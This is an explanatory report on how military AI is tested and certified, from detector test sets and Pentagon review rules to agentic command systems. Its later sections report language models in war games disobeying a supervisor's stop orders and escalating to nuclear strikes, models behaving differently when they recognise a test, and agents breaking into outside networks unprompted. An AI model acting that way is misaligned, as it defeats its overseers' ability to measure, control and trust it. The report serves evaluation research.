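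Repeated use weakens the independent test set as a safeguard. Suppose a poor model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and its developers submit ten retrained versions that are no better. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Under the manual, testers may enlarge the set over time, which helps if they add new scenes faster than developers learn about the old ones.

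Testers report accuracy, precision and recall, among other measures. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is a poor guide when targets are rare. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, a model that never reports a launcher is 98% accurate, but its recall, the share of launchers it detects, is zero.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. Ten conditions, such as light, dust and type of ground, with four settings each, give 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the manual recommends, instead covers interactions between small numbers of conditions. For example, with three conditions and two settings each, four runs cover every pair of settings.

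| Run | Light | Ground | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Grass | Clear |
| 2 | Day | Tarmac | Dusty |
| 3 | Dusk | Grass | Dusty |
| 4 | Dusk | Tarmac | Clear |

Testing all eight combinations would take twice as many runs. The reduction is far greater with ten conditions, where a few dozen runs can cover every pair. But a detector that fails only on dusty tarmac at dusk would pass all four runs in the table. Testers can look for such failures by covering groups of three conditions, which takes more runs.

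Two other techniques help find errors that nobody thought to look for. Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing gives the same input to similar systems and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault, although it misses errors the systems share.

The manual leaves each programme to choose its own required scores, and developers repeat the training until the model reaches them. Operational evaluation "must include" tests of the model inside the whole system but "may include" tests of the model by itself, so testers can skip the latter. Giving priority to whole-system tests makes sense for judging a weapon, but if a munition hits the wrong vehicle on the range, testers who skipped the model tests will find it harder to tell whether the detector, the tracker or the steering was at fault.

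### Simulation

US testers combine three kinds of test environment. Live tests use real people and equipment, virtual tests put real people in simulators, and constructive tests simulate both. The three can run at the same time, so a real drone flying over an empty range can react to simulated tanks. This lets testers study rare or dangerous situations, such as a lost radio link over a crowd, without endangering anyone.

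The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) says simulation is unavoidable because live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". It calls for testers to check simulations continuously and compare their predictions statistically with the results of physical tests. The manual requires these checks to focus on how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and its surroundings.

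The way testers connect the real and simulated parts affects what they measure. If they feed a computer-generated image of a tank straight into the drone's software, they bypass the lens, with its dirt, raindrops and vibration. The test can then show that the drone responds correctly to a detection, but it provides much less evidence about whether the camera and model would have detected the tank. Testers need tests that include the camera to measure how far simulator results differ from range results, and that difference limits what any number of simulated runs can establish.

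### Developmental trials

In developmental trials, engineers put the model into the weapon and check whether the whole system meets its requirements. The guidebook describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as frequently too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. For example, testers have nothing to count if the requirement is "attack enemy vehicles in all weather". They could count successes for "find this type of tank at two kilometres in daylight", but a munition could meet that requirement and still attack every harvester it passes.

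Fitting a model into a weapon can change how the model behaves. Engineers often shrink a model to run on a small onboard processor, such as by storing each weight with fewer digits. This shifts the model's scores slightly, so a detection that scored 0.51 may drop to 0.49, just below a threshold of 0.5. The manual therefore asks evaluators to consider the effects of this compression when a model moves between platforms.

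Testers can start on a substitute vehicle that is safer or cheaper than the real one. In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested learned dogfighting software on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, and in September 2023 the aircraft flew simulated combat against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA reported that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the software off during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that engineers can test learned flight control without losing an aircraft, but they provide little evidence about target recognition, because the software knew which aircraft was its opponent.

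Another method in the guidebook is runtime assurance. A simpler program, which engineers can check more thoroughly, monitors the complex one and takes over if the complex one is about to break a limit. This works well for limits that the simpler program can measure, such as altitude or the edge of an approved area. It cannot stop an attack on a harvester inside that area, because recognising the harvester is the difficult task that the designers gave to the learned model.

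The guidebook also points out that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. In the harvester case, the person who could most easily have prevented the strike may have been a range engineer who saw a tractor listed among the false detections and had to decide whether to report it.

### Operational trials

In operational trials, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. The trials assess whether a unit can carry out its mission with the weapon, rather than whether the weapon meets its specification. US law generally requires major weapon programmes to complete them before full production.

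Much of this testing concerns the system's users. The manual requires testers to judge how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. These requirements are closer than any accuracy score to predictability as the delegates in Geneva discussed it. They also apply to decision-support systems. Testers could mix known false targets into a list of proposals and count how many of those targets officers approve at 20 proposals an hour and at 200.

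According to DOT&E, surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. But surveys are a weak test of automation bias, because an officer who trusts the software too much may find the work easy and report no difficulty.

In a related set of trials, testers must attack the weapon itself by trying to deceive the model (evasion), corrupt its training data (poisoning), learn about it by querying it (interrogation) and retrieve information from it (extraction). These trials show better than ordinary runs how the weapon would perform against an enemy. But the attackers work for the same government as the testers and have a fixed period to succeed, while a real enemy may have months and several captured weapons.

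### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

An autonomous weapon that falls under the senior review in Directive 3000.09 needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

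The reviewers look at evidence from the earlier stages and do not run new trials. According to the Department of Defense summary, the directive requires a weapon to have shown appropriate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". Those conditions include possible enemy action, and the evidence must be proportionate to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions.

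As with the manual, none of this gives an error rate. The reviewers decide whether a range with 50 tanks and one tractor is "realistic" for a farming valley. They are senior enough to refuse a weapon that its developers want to field, but they depend on which tests the testers chose to run and how the developers summarise them.

The review also has wide exemptions. It does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, so a drone with target lock needs no senior review. Certain supervised defences against incoming attacks on bases, ships and vehicles are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. For decision-support systems like Maven, the main safeguards are the test manual and whatever rules commanders set for their use.

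A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. It is hard to decide which differences are substantial in a learned system, because retraining on 500 new pictures may change thousands of decisions without changing the code.

### Monitoring after fielding

The manual also covers testing after a system is fielded. Programme managers must set criteria in advance for when the system needs new tests. Test organisations must support ways to alert users, switch the system off or return to an earlier version if problems appear. They must also make it possible to notice data drift early.

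Drift is distribution shift that builds up gradually. Software can detect some of it without knowing which answers were right, for example if the pictures become darker or the average score falls. But the software may miss an increase in false tank reports at the start of the harvest, when the pictures and scores look normal. Somebody has to check what the munition hit to discover that increase.

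Those checks are difficult for a munition that destroys its own camera, and they require examining many strikes. Suppose the share of false targets has risen from 2% to 10%. Investigators who examine ten randomly chosen strikes have a 35% chance of finding no false target, and need to examine about 30 to bring that chance below 5%. Missed detections are even harder to count, because a munition that flies past a tank or an ambulance leaves no crater to inspect.

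A decision-support system can keep every image, score and approval, so it is much easier to monitor. But an army learns about errors only if people review the system's proposals after the strike and record whether they were correct.

### Staff cuts and faster approvals

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior leader). He described some of its functions as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cut left fewer people outside the military services who can examine a test plan and object to it. The services still run most operational trials themselves, so the amount of testing did not fall by half.

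In its March 2026 report, DOT&E announced that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals, so the 2024 manual may be revised or replaced. It wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between manufacturers' tests, developmental trials and operational trials. It also intends to use data from early product versions used in operations.

There are good reasons to combine trials. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, compared the Pentagon's test policies with those of leading companies. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for their views. The policies for the Pentagon's costliest programmes largely lacked these practices. Of the GAO's 13 recommendations, the Pentagon accepted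 seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Repeated testing suits a learned model better than one large trial at the end, because developers may retrain the model every few weeks.

Counting the manufacturer's own results towards the final judgement risks making that judgement less independent, so the people who judge the weapon need the training data and the model to check those results. Under the 2024 manual, testers should help to secure this access in the contract, before anyone knows whether the results will be unfavourable. With half its former staff, the office is less able to insist on this access.

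Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, many of which use learned detectors, shows how faster approval might work. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must reuse any existing test results from another service, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the paperwork continues. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version followed in November.

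Reusing test results is sensible for a radio or a battery, but a detector can face different surroundings within the "same use case". A system that protects one airfield in a desert and another beside a forest has the same task but receives very different images. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. That is reasonable when drones attack soldiers every day, but commanders can easily see the delay and won't know the error rate beside the forest until someone measures it.

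### The GAO's review of ten projects

In October 2026, the GAO published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports the main answers from the officials in charge.

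| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether monitoring would continue after fielding | 3 |

The first number sounds the most alarming but is the least informative, because a team that looks for risks should find some, and the other four projects may be safer, less advanced or less well examined. The third number is more worrying for learned systems, because monitoring is the only way to notice when the conditions of use change. But some of the projects were at an early stage, so the officials may not have planned that far ahead.

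Ten projects are too few to estimate results for all 300, and the answers are the officials' own accounts rather than measurements. The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction", so a project that ignores it has not necessarily broken a rule.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that promotes the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. A working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said more cooperation could have eased problems they had in that period. The GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action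 on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but had made neither change by 22 October.

In a speech in January, Hegseth defended the priority on speed, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disputes that there is such a trade-off, arguing that good testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do. He is right where tests reveal a limit that crews can work within, such as a detector's failure at dusk, but a commander who needs the weapon immediately still has to choose between an untested system and none.

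### Britain's rules

Britain organises the work around named people and a written argument. Parts of the UK Ministry of Defence have Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are accountable for how their organisations use AI. Their first joint account, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025), refers readers to the ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI for the detailed requirements.

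British defence contracts also commonly apply Defence Standard 00-056, which requires the contractor to supply a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British standard puts more weight on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, while the American manual puts more on who holds the test data. In the harvester case, testing on a secret set of images might reveal that the detector mislabels farm vehicles, even if the manufacturer didn't know. If a safety case named farmland as the place of use, the contractor would have to explain why results from a desert range apply there. An army could use both approaches, and the American guidebook recommends arguments similar to safety cases.

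### Failures in trials

The best-documented recent failures in trials involve American drone boats. In May 2025, more than a dozen boats running software from the company Anduril stopped working during a US Navy exercise off California, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that November. They had rejected commands and gone into an idle mode meant as a safety measure, which left them drifting in the way of other vessels. Sailors warned afterwards that such failures could lead to deaths.

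Reuters reported in August 2025 on two other incidents in Navy tests off California. In one, a drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat from another manufacturer ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a tug was towing a drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The tug capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

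The Wall Street Journal also reported engine damage during ground testing of Anduril's Fury jet drone and a 22-acre fire in Oregon after a test of the company's Anvil interceptor.

| Event | Reported cause | Learned-model failure? |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen boats stop, May 2025 | Software rejected commands and idled the boats | No sign of one |
| Collision of two drone boats, July 2025 | Software fault and human error | No sign of one |
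| Tug capsizes | Software fault and human error | No sign of one |
| Damage to the Fury's engine | Mechanical problem | No |
| Fire after the Anvil test | Not established in the public accounts | Unknown |

Anduril replied that setbacks like these are normal in weapons development, that companies hold trials to find failures, and that the incidents do not point to basic flaws in its technology. The first two points are largely right. A developer who never sees a failure is probably testing too gently, and engineers can repair a boat that stalls off California before it is needed in a war. Anduril's reply is less convincing where a trial endangers people who had no reason to expect it, as with the captain of the tug. It also does not cover failures in use. The newspaper reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their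 targets.

None of these events is good evidence for or against learned recognition. They do show that a weapon can behave unpredictably because its parts exchange messages badly, even if every model in it is excellent. They may also give a misleading picture of which failures are common, because a capsized tug has witnesses and is often filmed, while few people may read the spreadsheet entry for a detector that labels a tractor as a tank in a data test.

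One such failure became public because a general described it. In December 2021, Defense One reported on a US Air Force experiment with software for recognising missiles. The software had learned from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the software was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence in its answers was 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. This was a clear case of distribution shift. The testers found it by changing the viewing angle, which would have stayed the same in a test on more pictures from the first sensor.

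### Accuracy in the field

In February 2024, Bloomberg reported the most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven: people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%.

These figures are too old to describe the software that US forces used against Iran two years later. They are also incomplete, because "correctly identified" could mean recall or precision. Low recall mainly creates a risk that the army overlooks tanks, while low precision mainly creates a risk that it attacks other vehicles. No false-alarm rate or description of the pictures was given with the figures. The drop in snow still suggests that the setting mattered as much as the difference between person and machine.

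The 13,000 strikes that Maven supported in the war with Iran are no substitute for testing, because the total does not show how many of the targets were wrong.

Figures from Ukraine usually measure how often drones hit their targets, rather than how well software recognises them. In a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Much of the gain came from drones that no longer crashed or strayed when jamming cut the pilot's link. A pilot had usually already chosen the target, so a drone that hit a wrongly chosen lorry would count as a success. The estimate is therefore strong evidence that target lock works as guidance, but it provides almost no evidence about whether software can tell a lorry from a tank.

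### What secrecy hides

Armed forces have good reasons to withhold some test results. If an army published that its detector fails in dust, the enemy would drive over dry ground to raise dust. Armed forces also have good reason to withhold the independent test images, which would lose their value if developers could study them. For similar reasons, DARPA did not disclose whether the software or the human pilot won the dogfights in 2023.

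Secrecy also covers whether weapons have been reviewed at all. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the US Congressional Research Service, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review that the Pentagon introduced in 2012. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, an official replied that he could not comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the reviewers had approved every weapon, refused every weapon or never received one. Publishing the number of reviews and refusals would give an enemy little to exploit.

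Even unclassified rules can be hard to obtain. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The latest public version is from 2018. The 2026 text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that fully autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

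The GAO's review has a similar limit, since the published totals do not show which answers belong to which project. The three projects with uncertain monitoring might be harmless planning aids, or they might include one that picks out targets. Members of Congress and officials with the right clearance can ask which projects they are, but a court, a foreign ally or the family of someone killed in a strike usually has to start from what the armed force chooses to release.

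## Testing systems that plan and use tools

The Pentagon's 2024 test manual leaves out generative AI until test procedures for it mature, but the Pentagon is already building agentic systems for commanders. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which would make it a decision-support system.

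An agentic system is harder to check than a recognition model, whose boxes a tester can compare with a record of what was there. If a commander asks for options against missile launchers in a valley, an agentic system might search recent reports, call up a satellite image, run a detector on it, look up nearby hospitals, and pass the choice of weapon to a second agent, called a subagent. The final list may look sensible even if the system skipped the hospital search on that run, so a tester has to judge the whole chain of steps, which researchers call a trajectory.

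The system in service may also differ from the one testers examined, even if nobody has retrained the model. It may have stored notes from earlier missions, gained access to a new database, or started working with a subagent that another unit built.

### Errors along a chain

If a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

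$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904.$$

If each step in a ten-step task has a 99% chance of success, and errors at different steps are independent, about one task in ten would contain an error. With 50 steps, only about 61% of tasks would be free of errors. For 99% of ten-step tasks to be free of errors, each step would need a success rate of about 99.9%.

Real steps are rarely independent. If ten steps each fail on 1% of tasks, and they all fail on the same 1%, such as tasks in an area with an outdated map, the other 99% contain no errors. However the failures are related, they can't cause errors in more than 10% of tasks. Independent failures would cause errors in about 9.6%, which is close to the worst case.

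However, this holds only if each step still fails 1% of the time inside the chain. Testers who examine steps separately usually give each one correct inputs, but in the chain a step receives whatever the previous step produced. A wrong grid reference in step two can make the remaining eight steps useless, even if the software carries them out properly.

An agent can also correct some errors, for example by repeating a search when a launcher's coordinates turn out to be at sea. The table shows how much these differences affect a chain of ten steps.

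| What happens at each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 1% fail, independently | 90% |
| 1% fail, always on the same tasks | 99% |
| 3% fail, independently, because of poor inputs from earlier steps | 74% |
| 1% fail, but a check repairs 80% of the errors | 98% |
| The same check also spoils 1% of correct steps | 89% |

In the last case, the agent performs slightly worse than it would without the check. Testers therefore need to measure how self-correction affects correct work as well as how many errors it catches.

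Testing every chain of steps an agentic system might take is as impractical as testing a detector in every combination of light, ground and weather. Testers can at least choose those conditions for a detector, but an agentic system selects many of its own inputs, so two runs of the same scenario may draw on different sources.

### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether established test methods still work for agentic systems, which plan and use tools. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test and interviewed a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions in four groups and concluded that agentic systems weaken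 all of them.

| Group | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort the relevant behaviour into classes |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and databases stays the same |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process |
| Stability | Results remain valid until someone declares a change to the system |
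| Stability | The system's objective stays fixed |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to intervene |

In their view, the weak point is the argument that links test results to behaviour in the field. A tester may have accurate results and a clear requirement, but no good reason to think the results apply to the system a commander is using.

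### Sorting actions into classes

Testers save effort by dividing cases into classes that a system should handle the same way and trying a few from each. For a detector, one class might be lorries in daylight. Richard and colleagues apply the method to a system that proposes moving units between tasks. One proposal transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. Another reassigns the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins, leaving the main force exposed. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester could put them in the same class, try only the maintenance case and miss the dangerous one.

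The tester could add a class for units that protect an attack, but would have to think of it first. Detector tests have the same weakness when nobody thinks to include farm machinery. But a detector's labels come from a fixed list, while an agentic system can combine units, tools and data in ways nobody has listed.

### Changes through memory

Armed forces commonly repeat tests after a declared change, such as a new software version, but a system's memory can change its behaviour without any declared change. Richard and colleagues describe a system that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. The system stores its own inferences alongside sensor observations without marking which are which. If it infers during the night that a silent vessel is a warship, the officer who takes over in the morning may see only the label "warship".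 The label also affects what the system searches for and recommends next. Because the software version has not changed, nothing prompts a new test.

Wiping the memory at each change of watch would restore something close to the tested system, but would remove the continuity that makes it useful. Regular resets may still be worthwhile for software that proposes targets, especially if operators can reload confirmed observations afterwards.

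### Combining several agents

Another example in the study is a planning system whose three subagents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces, so they fail when the main agent combines them. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the conflict. Staff officers used to find such conflicts when they talked to each other to coordinate their plans, and the new system removes that step.

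Agents can also pass an error to one another until it looks like an established fact, much as the false report about the Chinese ship seemed more credible because it was in a standard format. According to Richard and colleagues, whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, attackers got unsafe outputs from two models less than 3% of the time when they attacked each model separately, but 43% of the time when they used the two in combination. Good test results for each model therefore do not establish that a system combining them is safe. The attackers chose the combination to cause harm, so 43% is not an estimate of how often a military planning system would produce unsafe outputs.

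Testing a group of agents as a whole is difficult because its results vary from run to run. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation. A tester who ran the group only once before a change and once after it could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

### Human supervision

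US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). If agents produce options within seconds, the main limit becomes the number of officers available to check them.

In the study's example, a system proposes new tasks for units whenever their status changes, so the officers' workload depends on how many proposals the software produces rather than how many they can handle. They have the least time for each proposal when fighting is most intense. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the proposals are excellent or that the officers have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Testers could also insert proposals they know to be wrong, as they could with lists of targets, to check whether the officers are still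 reading them.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues think testing can't currently support a broad claim about how an agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that testing might support once the methods mature.

| Group | What testers would try to establish | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The system is suitable for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a written description of the setting |
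| Specifiability | They can recognise a bad chain even if the final answer looks acceptable | Review of each recorded step |
| Specifiability | Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they happen | Formal proofs and checks on tool calls |
| Stability | They can tell a real change from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting state |
| Stability | They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replays with altered memory |
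| Stability | Corrections reach every conclusion that depends on a wrong fact in time | Records of what the system derived from each fact |
| Composability | They know how far the whole departs from its parts | The same scenarios with different arrangements of agents |
| Composability | They can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages |
| Composability | They can trace failures and see how errors spread | Errors planted where one agent hands work to another |
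| Composability | They can detect new abilities or goals that arise in the group | Monitoring during tests and use |

Supervisability is missing because assessing it requires experiments with people, and because testers must measure how well a system performs before they can judge whether operators trust it too much. This omission is serious for decision-support systems because armed forces rely on human approval to catch errors that testing missed.

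The claim about a stated role and setting follows the practice of driverless-car developers, who specify the roads, weather and speeds they designed a car for. A battlefield is harder to specify, and an enemy will try to create conditions outside the description.

Reviewing each step takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried using a second language model as a judge. In one benchmark that Richard and colleagues cite, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges better suited to sorting cases for further review than to certifying systems.

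Testers can find out whether memory changed a system's behaviour by running the same task with different stored notes and with none. They need a record of each note's origin to trace the change to a particular note, and few systems in use keep one. Armed forces could also keep a frozen copy of the certified system and run it on a sample of live inputs. A difference between its outputs and those of the system in use would reveal a change, but someone would still have to work out which outputs were better.

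Some of this evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues treat approval as a decision that an authority must keep renewing. Under their approach, the evidence has expiry conditions and the remaining uncertainty has a named owner. They leave the authority to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

### Limits of the study

Richard and colleagues inferred their conclusions from the properties of agentic systems and descriptions of test methods, rather than demonstrating them in operational trials. They reviewed public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

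The inference is strong on whether a system has changed, because a system with a month of stored notes is different from one with none. It is weaker on how much the change matters, because new notes might alter one recommendation in ten thousand or one in ten, and only trials could show which. Two human staffs given the same orders would also produce different plans, and the study did not measure whether agentic systems vary more.

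### Language models in simulated conflicts

Researchers have measured some of this behaviour in war games. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting as agents over many turns. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

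Drinkall also scored the models' tolerance for civilian harm, using a measure based on the casualty estimates in military doctrine. The average rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed the increase. The averages alone are not enough to tell whether the models' choices changed under similar conditions or the crisis simply worsened.

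The models were off-the-shelf and are now outdated, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The models chose from a set catalogue of actions, so the rates also depend on which actions it included. The experiment is stronger evidence that the choice of model matters than that any current system would attack civilians at these rates.

Other experiments have tested whether models escalate a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play military or foreign-policy decision-makers. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, some simulated runs ended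 in nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the risk. This result is a reason to test whether an agent obeys an order to stop, rather than assume that it will, although disobeying an order in a simulation is not the same as bypassing a real launch procedure.

### Tests that a model recognises

Models can sometimes recognise a test. Made-up country names, unusually tidy documents or a familiar puzzle may resemble tests in a model's training data, and the model may then behave differently from how it would in real use. It might be more cautious, or it might treat a nuclear strike as a move in a game.

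Suppose a model proposes an unlawful target in 1% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, testers will measure a rate of

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%.$$

In real use, where the model does not think it is being tested, the rate would be 10%. More tests of the same kind would measure the 2.8% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 10%. Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by using real records and the software's normal tools, but it is hard to prove that the model has not recognised it.

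Realistic tools also make testing riskier, because an agent with network access can affect systems outside the test, whereas an object detector can only return wrong bounding boxes. Richard and colleagues point to failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in their own cyber evaluations in July 2026. Help Net Security reports in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) that agents with no instruction to attack anything have broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers therefore need a setting that looks real to the model but is isolated from real networks.

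### What testing could show about Agent Network

Agent Network's first uses are in military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Help Net Security describes the project's scope under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy as running from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. An agent could help with several of those steps without selecting the target, but the options it leaves out would still affect the commander's choice.

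The department's announcement does not specify an error rate, test conditions or a date for results, and the department does not appear to have published any results since. It could make a narrow commitment using the approach of Richard and colleagues. Testers could fix the model and its tools, clear its memory and run 299 independent scenarios with a hospital near a launcher. If the agents never proposed the hospital as a target, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate for such scenarios is below 1%. This would not show that the options the agents propose are lawful in general, and adding a new database or subagent would weaken even that result.

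The promise that commanders "remain in charge of every decision" is harder to support because it depends on supervisability, and the study assesses no methods for that group. Relevant evidence would include how long commanders spend on each option, how often they reject one and how many planted errors they find. Requiring commanders to press "approve" would not be enough to support the promise.

The number of agents may be the largest practical problem. A defence intelligence official outside the programme told Defense One that people can build their own agents, but keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, not counting larger groups. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon wants units to share agents over a common network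 instead of each building its own. That would leave fewer agents to test, but an undetected fault in a shared agent could affect many units.

Defense One also cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that some tasks need more computation than a language model can perform when producing an answer. An agent can partly overcome this limit by passing the calculation to an ordinary program. Testers would then have to check that the agent calls the program when it should and uses the result correctly.

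US Army Cyber Command already gathers evidence on its agents while they are in use. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that people check the agents' work daily, retrain them when necessary and gradually let them do more on their own (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). The agents do cyber work rather than targeting, and all of it still has a human in the loop. The evidence will therefore show which errors people noticed, but it cannot directly establish what would happen once people stop checking.

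The same command is seeking an attack agent, ECHOTRIBBLE, meant to work with minimal human oversight. Help Net Security reports that it should send as little data as possible back to the Army and destroy itself when finished. Such an agent would leave investigators few records of what it had done.

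## What certification and legal review can add

Users of an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE depend mainly on what is established beforehand, and trials provide only part of that. Certifying authorities can also draw on records of how engineers built the system, mathematical proofs about its software, and limits that hold however the model behaves. A weapons review addresses whether a state could lawfully use the weapon at all.

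### How aviation certifies software

No feasible amount of testing can establish failure rates as low as civil aviation requires. DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for aircraft software, therefore focuses on how engineers write and check the program. It sorts software into five levels by the worst accident a failure could cause. The rules are strictest at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic.

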